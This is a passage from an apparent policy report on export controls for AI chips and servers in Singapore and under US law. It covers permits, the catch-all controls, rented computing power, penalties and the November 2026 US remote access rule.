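Using a figure from the wrong line of a data sheet is just as serious a mistake. The B300 board has a 32-bit speed of 600 teraflops. Someone who used that figure for APP would get 180 WT and apply for a permit they don't need. Manufacturers also advertise speeds for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. The EU's rules require the "dense" speed, which doesn't include this shortcut and is half as high for many chips. A chip advertised at 1,000 trillion sparse 8-bit operations per second seems to have a TPP of 8,000, but its dense speed may be 500 trillion, which gives 4,000.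 Nvidia's table for the B300 gives both speeds for 4-bit numbers but only the sparse speed for 8-bit numbers, and explains this in a footnote.

AMD (2026) and Intel publish APP values for their processors, which customers can use when checking a server. AMD reserves the right to change its values without notice. The value for one processor is not enough to determine whether a server with several is on the list.

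An American supplier may put the code 4A090 on an invoice, but SGCO 2025 has no such code. Even when the codes match, the wording of the control list entries can differ, so Singapore Customs accepts foreign codes only as a starting point. The customs code used for tariffs (the HS code) doesn't show whether a server is controlled either, because it identifies the type of goods and not whether they meet the specifications on the control list. On a Singaporean permit application, dual-use codes have the prefix DL, as in DL4A003.

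Singapore Customs' examples of common offences include declaring an incorrect product code and assuming that an exemption from another country's licence rules also applies in Singapore.

### Asking Singapore Customs

An exporter who is still unsure can search a database of products that Singapore Customs has already assessed, or apply for advice. According to the agency's *Determination of Strategic Goods*, an application may take up to 30 days and covers only one product, so each server model may need its own application. Applications are voluntary, and the agency says companies get an answer faster by classifying products themselves.

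The applicant submits brochures, detailed specifications and, if the product uses encryption, a questionnaire. For re-exported goods, the agency also asks for any export authorisation from the country of origin, which could reveal that an American or Taiwanese authority set conditions on a server before it reached Singapore. The applicant also states the intended end use on the form. This cannot change a product's list status but may alert officials to a suspicious deal. A company that correctly classifies its own server as unlisted never has to give officials this information.

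Singapore Customs provides the database entries for general reference only and accepts no liability for what companies do based on them. A company with an unusual server configuration should be wary of relying on the result for a similar server, because a different number of processors or a different connection between them can change whether the server exceeds the limit.

### Model weights

No entry in the four regimes' lists mentions AI model weights. The software entries for computers mainly cover programs specially designed to develop or produce listed equipment, and a general-purpose language model does not fit that description. There may be narrow exceptions. For example, entry 4D004 covers software specially designed to generate or deliver intrusion software, so it might apply to a model trained specifically for hacking, if weights count as software.

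Even a broad reading would exclude models that anyone can download, because the general notes exempt most software and technology in the public domain. A multilateral control on weights would therefore need a new entry, which would matter mainly for models that companies keep private.

The United States briefly tried to control such models on its own. A rule that took effect on 13 January 2025 controlled closed model weights, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), and companies generally had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May, the Department of Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it.

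## Getting a permit in Singapore, and what the permit rules leave out

A company that exports a server with eight H100 processors from Singapore needs a permit and must apply at least five working days before loading. The rules are looser if the server only changes aircraft in Singapore, and they do not normally apply if a Singaporean middleman arranges its sale from Taiwan to Malaysia. Singapore also has a catch-all control for unlisted goods, but it covers only goods meant for weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that can carry them, so it would not stop a sale of unlisted AI chips to a foreign army for conventional war.

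### Deciding which activity is involved

Singapore's main export control law, the SGCA, regulates five activities, and a trader first has to work out which one applies. The answer depends on the shipping documents as well as the route. Suppose a manufacturer in Taiwan flies servers to Singapore, and they then go on to Malaysia. If the documents name a Singaporean company as the consignee (the recipient of the cargo), the second leg is an export. If one airway bill covers the whole journey and names no consignee in Singapore, the change of aircraft is transhipment. If the servers stay on the same aircraft, the stop is transit. Cargo on a foreign ship that sails through Singapore's waters without stopping does not count as being brought in transit.

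Electronic transfer covers technology and software. Under the Act, as published by Singapore Statutes Online, a person transmits technology by sending it electronically from Singapore, or by making it available on a computer in Singapore so that someone abroad can access it. Singapore Customs' *What Are "Strategic Goods"?* (2026) lists sharing technology in a virtual meeting as another example. The person abroad can be the same person who made the technology available, so an engineer who saves a controlled chip design on an office server in Singapore and opens it during a business trip abroad may need a permit.

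The Act exempts technology in the public domain. It also exempts transfers necessary for a patent application, for research with no practical application, or for installing, running and repairing goods that left Singapore lawfully. A supplier can therefore email a customer the repair instructions for a server it has lawfully exported, but the exemption does not cover plans for building another one.

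Brokering means arranging or negotiating a deal that the broker knows, or has reason to believe, will move goods or technology from one foreign country to another. Companies that only provide transport, finance or insurance for the deal are exempt.

| Activity | Listed items that need permission | When to apply |
|---|---|---|
| Export, including re-export | All goods in the control list (SGCO) | 5 working days before loading |
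| Transhipment | A separate list in the Fourth Schedule to the Regulations; other listed goods if they stay too long | 5 working days before loading |
| Transit | A separate list in the Fifth Schedule; other listed goods if they stay too long | 5 working days before arrival |
| Electronic transfer | All technology and software in the SGCO | 7 working days before transmission |
| Brokering | Five military categories and related technology | 14 working days before brokering |

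### Applying for a permit

The ordinary permit covers a single shipment. Traders apply through TradeNet, Singapore's electronic system for trade declarations, and must provide the product's control-list code and supporting documents. In most licensing systems these documents include an end-user statement, in which the final customer gives its name, describes how it will use the goods and promises not to pass them on without permission. According to Singapore Customs' *Permit and Registration Requirements Overview*, the agency processes applications only after it has all the required documents, so a trader whose customer is slow to sign may need more than five days.

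The Director-General of Customs can grant the permit, refuse it or attach conditions. An applicant can appeal to the minister, whose decision is final.

Singapore Customs requires two permits when strategic goods leave a free trade zone (an area where traders can hold foreign goods before paying duty) and go by road to Malaysia. The first covers the move to the land checkpoint, and the second covers the export. The export application must cite the first permit's number, which lets officials connect the two movements.

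After the shipment or electronic transfer, the trader must keep the records that the Regulations require and give officials any required reports based on those records.

### Bulk permits for approved companies

Five working days is a long wait for a distributor that ships servers every day, but it can apply for a bulk permit, which covers many transactions over a period that Singapore Customs sets. Singapore Customs' *Bulk Permit* describes two versions. One approves several products for named consignees or end users, and the other approves them for whole destination countries. The country version does not cover transhipment, and neither version covers transit. The definition of a bulk permit in Singapore Statutes Online's *Strategic Goods (Control) Regulations* (2004) also omits transit.

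To qualify, a company needs a good compliance record and at least an "Enhanced" rating under TradeFIRST, the agency's system for assessing traders. It also needs an internal compliance programme with seven elements: a commitment from the company, appointed control officers, product screening, end-user screening, record keeping, staff training and audits. Officials visit the site to check that the programme works.

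The company must still make a TradeNet declaration for each shipment, but it can do so just before handing over the cargo. It has to report changes to its structure or compliance staff within 14 days and keep records of all its strategic goods transactions for at least five years. Global Compliance News, a legal news site, advises bulk permit holders and registered brokers to ask Singapore Customs when their monthly reports are due.

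The country version shifts much of the work of checking buyers from officials to the company. If Singapore Customs approves H100 servers for Malaysia, the company's staff decide whether a new Malaysian customer is a real data-centre operator or a front. That is reasonable for a manufacturer with regular customers and something to lose. It would be risky for a young trading company that mainly resells scarce chips, though such a company might struggle to get the required rating.

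### Looser rules for goods passing through

Section 5 of the Act prohibits anyone from exporting strategic goods, transhipping them or bringing them in transit without a permit, and the agency's overview page repeats this rule. But the minister can exempt activities by regulation, and in practice the rule for goods passing through is narrower. Feroz told exporters in November 2025 that items in the Fourth and Fifth Schedules always need a permit, while other strategic goods need one only if they stay in the free trade zone for more than 21 days (air cargo) or 45 days (sea cargo).

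An H100 server is on the main control list under 4A003, so exporting it always requires a permit. Transhipping it also requires one if the Fourth Schedule includes that code. If the code is not included, the server can wait almost three weeks for its next flight without a permit. Singapore Customs' *Circular 08/2025* (2025) confirms that the latest update to the control list did not change the scope of the Regulations.

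Singapore has a good practical reason for the shorter schedules. Its ports handle huge numbers of containers that nobody in Singapore has bought or sold, and requiring a permit for every listed item in them would delay a lot of harmless trade. But the shorter schedules also mean that a trader can sometimes choose the looser rules. A company that doesn't want officials to examine a deal has a reason to send the goods on a through airway bill instead of having a Singaporean company receive them first.

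Brokers must register only for goods in the five military categories of the Brokering Order and for some related technology. The technology counts only if it is necessary to develop, produce or use those goods, according to Sushant Shukla's *Strategic Goods (Control) (Brokering) Order 2019*, an overview on the website Legal Wires. A Singaporean company that arranges for listed servers to be shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia therefore needs a permit only if it has reason to suspect a link to weapons of mass destruction.

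### Would the catch-all control stop a military sale?

The catch-all control applies to any goods or technology, listed or not, and to all five activities. It requires a permit if the goods have a link to a "relevant activity", which means work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or on missiles that can deliver them. A trader needs a permit in any of three situations:

- an authorised officer has notified the trader that the goods are intended, or likely, to be used for a relevant activity
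- the trader knows that someone intends to use them that way
- the trader has reasonable grounds to suspect it

(For transit, approval from a senior officer can replace the permit.)

Some parts of this rule are broad. A partial link is enough, so the rule covers a laboratory that spends most of its computing time on weather forecasts and a little on warheads. "Relevant activity" includes detecting chemical weapons as well as making them, so a sale to a civil defence agency can require a permit. The test for missiles is what they can carry, so if engineers use AI chips to design a rocket that could deliver a nuclear warhead, the rule covers the chips even if the army plans to fit a conventional one.

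A trader also can't avoid the rule by asking no questions, because reasonable grounds for suspicion are enough for it to apply. A trader can defend themselves by proving that they made all reasonable inquiries and were satisfied with the answers.

But suppose a foreign army tells an exporter that it wants B300 servers, which 4A003 does not cover, to train a model that finds tanks in drone footage. Tanks and ordinary drones are not weapons of mass destruction, so the catch-all control does not require a permit. Singapore Customs could not require one by notifying the exporter either, because an officer's notice has to concern a relevant activity. Unless the server is listed for another reason, such as its encryption, the SGCA does not stop the sale.

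Article 4 of the European Union's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, includes a catch-all control for conventional military use. It applies only if the buyer's country or the destination is under an arms embargo imposed by the EU, the UN Security Council or the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. The EU's restrictions on arms sales to China rest on a political declaration from 1989, so it is debatable whether China counts as under an embargo.

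The EU also defines military end use narrowly. The definition covers items that go into listed military goods, as well as equipment for developing, producing or maintaining those goods. Chips inside a missile guidance unit clearly fit this definition, and servers used to design a tank probably do. Servers that analyse intelligence in an army data centre fit it less well.

| Buyer of an unlisted AI chip | Singapore's SGCA | EU catch-all |
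|---|---|---|
| Army of a country without an arms embargo, for finding targets | No permit | No licence |
| Arms maker in an embargoed country, for designing tanks | No permit, though sanctions rules might apply | Licence probably required |
| Institute designing missiles that can carry nuclear warheads | Permit required | Licence required |

Singapore is stricter than the EU about what a trader should have suspected. Under the EU rule, an exporter that is aware of a forbidden use must tell the authorities, who then decide whether the export needs a licence. Suspicion alone triggers this duty only in member states that have chosen to add that requirement. The EU also needs its catch-all less for AI hardware, because its control list now covers the most powerful chips, whoever the buyer is.

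Singapore has sometimes restricted conventional military trade by destination instead. Its sanctions regulations prohibit trade in arms and related matériel with several countries. According to AEB, since 16 March 2022 Singapore has also prohibited the export, transhipment and transit to Russia of classes of goods listed in another schedule. These rules do not cover chip exports to an army in a country that Singapore has not sanctioned. To control those exports, the government would have to list the chips or extend the catch-all control to conventional military users. A minister can list the chips by order, but Parliament would probably have to amend the Act to extend the catch-all, because the Act defines "relevant activity".

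### Renting out computing power

Renting out computing power on an AI server in Singapore to a foreign customer who uses it remotely does not appear to be a transfer under the SGCA. An export means taking goods out of Singapore, and the server stays there. A transmission must involve technology or software, and processing time is neither.

The provider could still need a permit for what is on the server. If it installs listed chip-design software and gives a customer abroad access, it has made that software available from a computer in Singapore. The Act gives a defence to someone who had no reason to believe that a person abroad would gain access, but a cloud company with foreign customers could hardly use it.

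The output of rented servers can also be controlled. If a customer uses them to design a listed type of chip and then downloads the design, technology has left Singapore. It may be hard to say whether the customer or the provider transmitted it, and the provider may not know what the files contain. A trained model is less likely to be controlled, because it is doubtful that model weights are technology as the Act defines it.

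The gap exists even for weapons of mass destruction, because the catch-all control applies only if goods or technology cross the border. If a foreign laboratory rented servers in Singapore to simulate a nuclear explosion, sending the results abroad might well qualify, but running the simulation would not. Other Singaporean laws, including sanctions on particular countries, could still prohibit the service.

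The brokering rules cover hire as well as sale, but only if the contract is likely to move goods from one foreign country to another. So a Singaporean agent who finds a Chinese customer for servers already installed in Malaysia is not brokering under the SGCA.

This treatment makes sense for a law written in 2002 to control things that leave the country. For AI, the odd result is that a company unable to get a permit to export H100 servers to a customer could keep them in Singapore and rent them to that customer instead, though American law may still restrict the arrangement.

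### Penalties and past cases

The largest fines depend on the value of the goods, and a single shipment of AI servers can be worth millions of dollars.

| Offence under the SGCA | Maximum fine | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer or brokering without the required permission, first conviction | S$100,000 or three times the value of the goods, whichever is greater | 2 years |
| The same, later convictions | S$200,000 or four times the value, whichever is greater | 3 years |
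| Breaching a prescribed permit condition | S$50,000 | 12 months |
| False or misleading information in a permit application | S$50,000 | 12 months |
| Failing to keep required records or answer an official request | S$10,000 | 6 months |

A court can impose both a fine and a prison term. It can also order the goods forfeited, even if nobody has been charged. Directors and managers are also liable if they agreed to the offence or it resulted from their neglect.

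For servers worth S$20 million, the maximum fine for a first unlicensed export is S$60 million. The maximum fine for lying in the permit application is S$50,000, which is 0.25 per cent of the servers' value. A prosecutor might argue that a permit obtained with a false end user did not authorise the real shipment, so the larger maximum would apply.

Singapore Customs can also settle some offences without a trial, for at most S$10,000 each. This is a sensible way to deal with a wrong product code, but the payment would be trivial to a company that made millions from the shipment.

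These penalties apply to a false statement about an unlisted server only if the trader makes it in an application under the SGCA or in answer to an official demand for information. Other laws cover ordinary trade declarations. This helps explain why prosecutors in Singapore's server cases have relied on fraud charges.

Singapore Customs publishes examples of past enforcement, none of which involves computers or AI chips. A court fined a freight forwarder for exporting military electronic connectors without a permit and declaring them as ordinary ones. Two people received prison sentences of 9 and 18 months for brokering arms to Syria. A company paid a settlement after arranging the disposal of old ammunition abroad without registering as a broker. A Singaporean man was extradited to the United States and sentenced to 57 months in prison there for conspiring to support a terrorist organisation.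 The page gives no totals for permits, refusals or prosecutions, so readers cannot tell from it how often the agency finds violations.

Officials can require information from anyone they believe has it and search premises in free trade zones, but their powers to share what they collect are narrower. They can pass information obtained under the Act's reporting rules to a foreign government for a prosecution there only if the company concerned consents, or if the offence involves strategic goods or something that may be used for weapons of mass destruction. An American investigator asking about smuggled B300 servers might therefore have to argue that they could help to design a nuclear weapon. That is technically plausible for a fast computer, but it has little to do with why the United States controls them.

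### What Circular 09/2025 adds

For unlisted servers, officials depend largely on ordinary trade declarations, and these have often been vague. A trader could describe a rack of AI servers in the general words of its customs tariff code, or give a model number with no explanation. On 14 October 2025, Singapore Customs' *Full Declaration of Product Information in Permit Applications* (2025), also known as Circular 09/2025, told traders to stop doing this. It asks for six kinds of information, where applicable:

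- a clear description of the goods
- the brand
- the model
- the supplier or manufacturer
- the end use, including any further assembly
- other relevant remarks about the goods or the shipment

The agency says this will give it "better visibility of the cargo flows through Singapore". With accurate declarations, an officer could search for every shipment of a particular Nvidia server, see who supplied it, and notice if a small trading company suddenly declared hundreds of them. This would work even for servers that are not on the control list, which makes the circular more useful than the list for the newest AI hardware. A general description such as "computer parts" would also become a reason to inspect a shipment, because traders can no longer claim they weren't asked for more detail.

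The circular does not create a new permit requirement. Because the trader supplies the information, a smuggler can declare an older model or invent a data centre as the end use, and officials will find out only if they open the box or check with the customer. The six fields also omit the name of the final user, which an investigator would most want to know.

Circular 09/2025 applies only when someone applies for a permit, so Singapore Customs does not learn through it about servers that a Singaporean company buys abroad and has delivered to another country, or about customers who rent computing power from abroad. For goods that pass through Singapore, the circular warns that the authorities will act against traders who make false declarations to evade "export controls that they are subject to", a phrase that is not limited to Singapore's own controls.

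## Meeting United States rules on chips in Singapore

A Singaporean company that sells a server with eight B300 processors to another company in Singapore needs no permit from Singapore Customs, because the server does not leave the country. Since 19 November 2026, however, the seller has usually needed a licence from the US government. The United States applies its export law to advanced AI chips wherever they are, and its newest rule also covers data centres that rent out the chips' computing power. Singapore does not enforce US export law, but its government has offered to help US officials check how companies in Singapore use the chips.

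### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, continue to apply to goods after they change hands. A server built in Texas is still subject to the EAR when a company in Singapore re-exports it to Malaysia or sells it to another company in Singapore, which the regulations call an in-country transfer.

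A server built outside the United States can fall under the regulations because of its American parts. The regulations generally cover a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up more than 25 per cent of its value, or more than 10 per cent if it is going to one of a few destinations such as Iran. Lawyers call anything below the limit *de minimis*.

Neither test clearly covers a processor that Nvidia designs in California and TSMC makes in Taiwan, but the foreign direct product rule does. It applies to certain foreign-made goods if they are the direct product of American technology or software, or if the essential equipment in the factory that made them is. Every advanced chip factory uses some American tools, so the rule covers practically any advanced AI chip, including one that a Singaporean company designed. The chip stays under American law even after a manufacturer builds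 it into a foreign-made board or server, according to National Law Review (2026).

Whether a sale needs a licence then depends on the destination, the use and the buyer. Since 17 November 2023, BIS has required one for advanced chips going to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This applies wherever the company itself is located, so a sale to the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company needs a licence too. BIS confirmed this on 31 May 2026 after changes to other rules had left some doubt, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.

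American officials have no police powers in Singapore, but they can fine a foreign company or put it on the Entity List, which cuts it off from American goods. In June 2026 the German manufacturer Bosch agreed to pay about $36 million for sending Huawei some $72 million of foreign-made sensors and car software without a licence, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026). In February the toolmaker Applied Materials paid $252 million for shipping equipment to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to China. The penalty was twice the value of the equipment, the most the statute allows.

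### From the first chip controls to the H200 policy

The controls first covered sales to China, then spread to other countries as officials tried to close off indirect routes. Until November 2026, an ordinary Singaporean company could buy the chips without an American licence.

| Date | American measure | Main effect in Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Licences for advanced AI chips and servers going to China | Resale to China needs a licence |
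| 17 November 2023 | Revised chip thresholds; more destinations; the headquarters rule | Chinese companies' local subsidiaries need a licence |
| 15 January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule published | Licences and quotas due from May 2025, but never enforced |
| 15 January 2026 | Case-by-case review of H200-class sales to China | None for resellers, since it covers only exports from the United States |
| 19 November 2026 | Remote access rule | Licences for most buyers; checks on data centre customers |

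The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in its last week. The rule let 18 allies buy chips without a quota and kept a presumption of denial for China and other arms-embargoed countries. Every other country, including Singapore, received a default allocation of 790 million TPP (the American measure of AI speed), according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so this allowed about 50,000 of them. An exception for small orders also let each buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply.

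In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved customers in China could buy Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. BIS had previously reviewed such sales with a presumption of denial, but it now reviews them case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*). AMD's MI325X qualifies for case-by-case review with a TPP of 20,919, but Nvidia's B200 exceeds the limit at 36,000.

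The applicant must show that the sale will not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product. The policy covers only exports from the United States, so a Singaporean reseller cannot use it to sell H200s it already holds in Singapore. Nvidia may therefore get permission to supply a Chinese customer that the reseller is not allowed to supply.

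### The new licence for Singapore and four other countries

BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 16 November 2026 and published it on 19 November, when it took effect. Data centres have 90 days to get a licence for services they already provide. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* wrongly gave the rule's starting date as 90 days after publication. The rule is an "interim final" one, which means that it binds companies while BIS collects comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. Shipments already on their way on 19 November could go ahead under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days.

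The first main change is a licence requirement for advanced AI chips, and servers containing them, sent to or within Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. BIS considers that these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) counts about 45 destinations for which such a licence is now required, up from about 40. Officials review applications for the five new destinations case by case, considering American security and foreign policy, how effective the country's own export controls are, and how well it works with BIS on enforcement.

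The requirement depends on where the goods are sent, not where they are billed. If a Singaporean company orders servers in Taiwan for delivery to Germany, the new licence for Singapore does not apply. This matters because most of the Nvidia chips billed to Singapore never arrive there. The prime minister, Lawrence Wong, expected some effect on transhipment and said "I think we can manage that impact", according to The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. He was more concerned about chips for companies and data centres in Singapore.

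No licence is necessary if the final recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. Instead, the supplier must report each month who took part in the transaction, who owns them, where the goods went, and the product, quantity and TPP. "So two companies in the same building in Singapore could face quite different rules," Ramkishen Rajan, an economist at the National University of Singapore, says in The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*. Amazon's data centre in Singapore can receive B300 servers without a licence, while the national telecoms company, Singtel, has to wait for one.

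The location of a company's headquarters is a rough guide to whether its servers will reach China. BIS probably favours American companies as much for convenience as to reduce risk, since it can more easily demand records from them and punish them for lying. Under a different arrangement for the United Arab Emirates, named companies receive chips without a licence, and BIS presumes that it will approve most other applications. BIS linked that treatment to a defence partnership and promises to invest in American data centres.

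The rule also affects Singaporean chip designers. A factory or packaging company now needs a licence to transfer certain advanced AI chips unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer counts as "authorised". To be authorised, a designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in a country from one of two favoured groups, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Singapore is in neither group, so a Singaporean designer of such chips has to seek individual approval.

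### The worldwide control on data centres

Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips have often rented time on them in other countries. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that chips rented abroad supply about a fifth of China's AI computing power, and a third of what its companies can use to train the most advanced models. It describes these figures as illustrative, but even half as much rented computing power would be a large gap in the controls.

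The November rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows that the centre provides or will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts the threshold into equivalent amounts of hardware. The table adds Nvidia's Rubin processor, using the company's preliminary figures.

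| Processor | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 42 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 28 |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 86 | 11 |

A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 95 of them need roughly one megawatt before cooling. That is a small installation compared with the data centres above 10 megawatts that BIS had advised exporters to look at closely in May 2025. The threshold will also become stricter without any amendment, because fewer chips are needed to reach it with each new generation.

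Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between sites that work as a single pool, even if only a digital network connects the sites. Customers cannot avoid it by renting through an intermediary, and the rule also covers non-Chinese customers that train models for a Chinese company or supply models to one. Suppliers must also check for indirect ownership and control, which BIS included to stop companies from escaping the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". A Chinese AI company that moves its headquarters to Singapore may therefore still be covered.

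Under the EAR, "knowing" of a forbidden use includes being aware that one is highly probable. A supplier must now get information about how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre refuses or is unable to provide it, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, and the supplier must resolve the doubt before it ships anything.

BIS also reinterpreted the headquarters rule of 2023, which covers chips supplied "for an entity" from China. According to the bureau, those words have always included chips in a foreign data centre if a Chinese company is the main remote user, with more than 50 per cent of the computing power. The two tests catch different cases:

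- If a data centre has 500 H100s and a Chinese company rents 300, the company uses only 4.7 million TPP but 60 per cent of the capacity. The 2023 rule applies.
- If a data centre has 10,000 H100s and the company rents 800, it uses 8 per cent of the capacity but 12.7 million TPP. The new rule applies.

The legal basis for this is uncertain. BIS had long advised that providing computing power was not subject to the EAR, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether existing law supports every part of the rule. BIS has a stronger legal case when it restricts the supply of new chips to a data centre, which is an ordinary export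 or transfer, than when it treats a change of customer as a new transfer of chips that have not moved.

The claim about 2023 looks particularly weak. Companies had relied on published guidance, and BIS now invites them to report themselves for following it. A court might well refuse to punish rentals that ended before November 2026, but few companies that depend on Nvidia will want to go to court to find out.

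The control does not cover computing power from data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia. It also exempts services used only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that ranks products or videos, if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. The rule seems inconsistent about this exemption. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the introduction elsewhere gives such services only 90 days before they need a licence. Inspectors would have trouble telling from outside whether a processor is ranking videos or generating them.

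BIS reviews license applications under the new control case by case, but applies a presumption of denial to most direct sales to China. So on paper, a Chinese company has a better chance of renting B300s in Singapore than of buying them.

### The end of the control on model weights

The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control, under the code 4E091, on the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), exporting these weights would have required a licence, with a presumption of denial for most destinations, including Singapore.

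A special foreign direct product rule applied to models trained abroad, treating the data centre as a factory and the model as its product. A Singaporean company that trained such a model on Nvidia chips in Singapore would have needed American permission to send the weights to Indonesia, even if all its engineers and data were Singaporean.

The November rule keeps this idea only indirectly, as the model file itself no longer has an entry. If the company uses more than 12 million TPP of rented chips to train a model for a Chinese client, the data centre and its suppliers need a licence for the chips.

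### What a Singaporean reseller has to do

A reseller should first ask its supplier for the product's American classification. If the code is 3A090 or 4A090, the new rule probably applies, whether or not the product is on Singapore's own list. If the supplier needs a licence to deliver to Singapore, it will ask who will use the servers, and a distributor that buys for stock may not know yet.

The reseller then needs to check its own sale. The table covers the case where the reseller sells one H100 server, which is on Singapore's control list, and has no reason to suspect a link to weapons of mass destruction.

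| Buyer | American licence | Singaporean permit |
|---|---|---|
| Singaporean company, for use in Singapore | Required; reviewed case by case | None |
| American company's data centre in Singapore | None, if the seller files monthly reports | None |
| German manufacturer in Germany | None | Required |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany | Required; probably refused | Required |
| Company in China | Required; probably refused | Required |

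The answers for the American data centre and the German manufacturer change if the reseller knows the server will help a data centre exceed the 12 million TPP limit. Servers the reseller bought before 19 November are not exempt, because each later sale is a new transfer.

For a sale to a data centre, the reseller must obtain the operator's customer checks and keep a record of them. If the sale needs no licence, the reseller must also tell the buyer in writing that a later change to a restricted use will need BIS approval. These requirements apply in addition to Singapore's own permit requirement, which an American licence does not satisfy.

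The head of PwC Singapore's customs practice writes in *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls* (The Business Times) that shipments are stalling while companies work out what the rule requires. Nvidia and other suppliers have reportedly paused or reduced deliveries to Singapore, although the government calls those reports unconfirmed. The same article notes that at least four of the ten businesses BIS penalised in 2026 had dedicated trade compliance functions, so having such a team does not guarantee that a company will avoid mistakes.

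### What a data centre operator has to do

An operator's first problem is getting new hardware. Singtel has installed 4 of the 6 megawatts planned for RE:AI, its Nvidia processor rental service. It expects little immediate disruption because its customers are mainly Singaporean public bodies and researchers. The chips for the remaining 2 megawatts will presumably need a licence. Digital Realty, an American operator with data centres in Singapore, thinks the exemption might give it an advantage.

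That exemption covers only the licence requirement for Singapore as a destination. An American operator in Singapore must still follow the worldwide rule on Chinese customers, and so must an operator that bought its servers second-hand and had no part in importing them.

The operator next has to find out who owns its customers and add up the computing power it provides to those the rule covers. Suppose it rents 700 H100s to one Chinese company and 100 to another, unrelated one. Each is below the limit, but together they exceed it, at about 12.7 million TPP. Katten advises operators to track the total for each customer group, while WilmerHale describes a threshold that counts the access of all covered companies at the site. The rule refers to "companies" in the plural, so a cautious operator would add the two together and apply for a licence.

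If the operator was already above the threshold when the rule appeared, it has until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. After that it faces "future export restrictions", which could mean that no supplier will sell it chips. Applying by that date may not be enough, and the rule does not cover cases where BIS fails to answer in time. According to ChinaTalk, BIS expects about a hundred extra applications a year. That seems low for a rule that covers five countries as well as data centres worldwide.

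An operator's duty continues after it accepts a customer. If a Singaporean company that rents 1,000 H100s is later bought by a Chinese group, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs its authorisation, even though the servers have not moved. Katten suggests contract terms that forbid resale to restricted companies and let the operator audit customers and suspend the service. An operator that rents whole buildings to cloud companies will need those terms most, because it may never know who the final users are.

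Singapore's own law requires none of these checks for ordinary rentals.

### What Singapore has promised to do

Singapore's government set out its policy on other countries' chip controls in Circular 01/2025 of 4 April 2025, the joint advisory from Singapore Customs and the trade ministry. The circular keeps Singapore's usual distinction between multilateral and unilateral controls. It tells businesses to take other countries' controls into account, but does not make breaching them an offence in Singapore.

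It also warns that the government "does not condone" companies using their links with Singapore to get round those controls. This applies to all trading partners, and therefore covers Chinese export controls as well as American ones. The government promises action under Singaporean law against "fraudulent or dishonest practices". Otherwise, it advises companies to screen customers and end users, look for warning signs such as strange shipping routes, and consult a lawyer when necessary.

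In practice, a breach of American rules can lead to a prosecution in Singapore if it involves a false statement. If a reseller tells its American supplier that servers will stay in Singapore and secretly sends them to China, prosecutors may be able to charge it with fraud. A reseller that openly sells B300 servers to a Chinese company and declares them correctly may break American law without committing any offence in Singapore.

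Singapore has kept this policy since the November rule, but has put more emphasis on cooperation. On 17 November, Wong said the government could help American officials carry out checks in Singapore and knew exactly how data centres there were using advanced chips. A week later, during a visit to Canberra, he said the country did not want to be "used and abused as a conduit" for evading American controls. BIS had already carried out checks in Singapore in June 2025, when it inspected goods, documents and end-use compliance at Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company discussed in the next section.

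The government also wants "trusted access" for legitimate companies, according to a joint statement on the rule by its trade and digital ministries, quoted in CNA's *Singapore assessing impact of new US chip export controls*. On the same day, the digital minister, Josephine Teo, met Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, and they agreed to follow up on practical arrangements. Neither side has explained what these would be. They could range from faster licences for named companies to an exemption like the one in the UAE, and Washington might ask for regular inspections in return.

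### Arguments over the policy

American rules change too quickly for another country to enforce them easily. Washington abandoned the Diffusion Rule four months after publishing it. It went from refusing H200 sales to China to considering them within a year, and then announced that a phrase from 2023 had always covered rentals. If Singapore had written each version into its law, it would have had to amend it several times and might have prosecuted people for sales that Washington later allowed.

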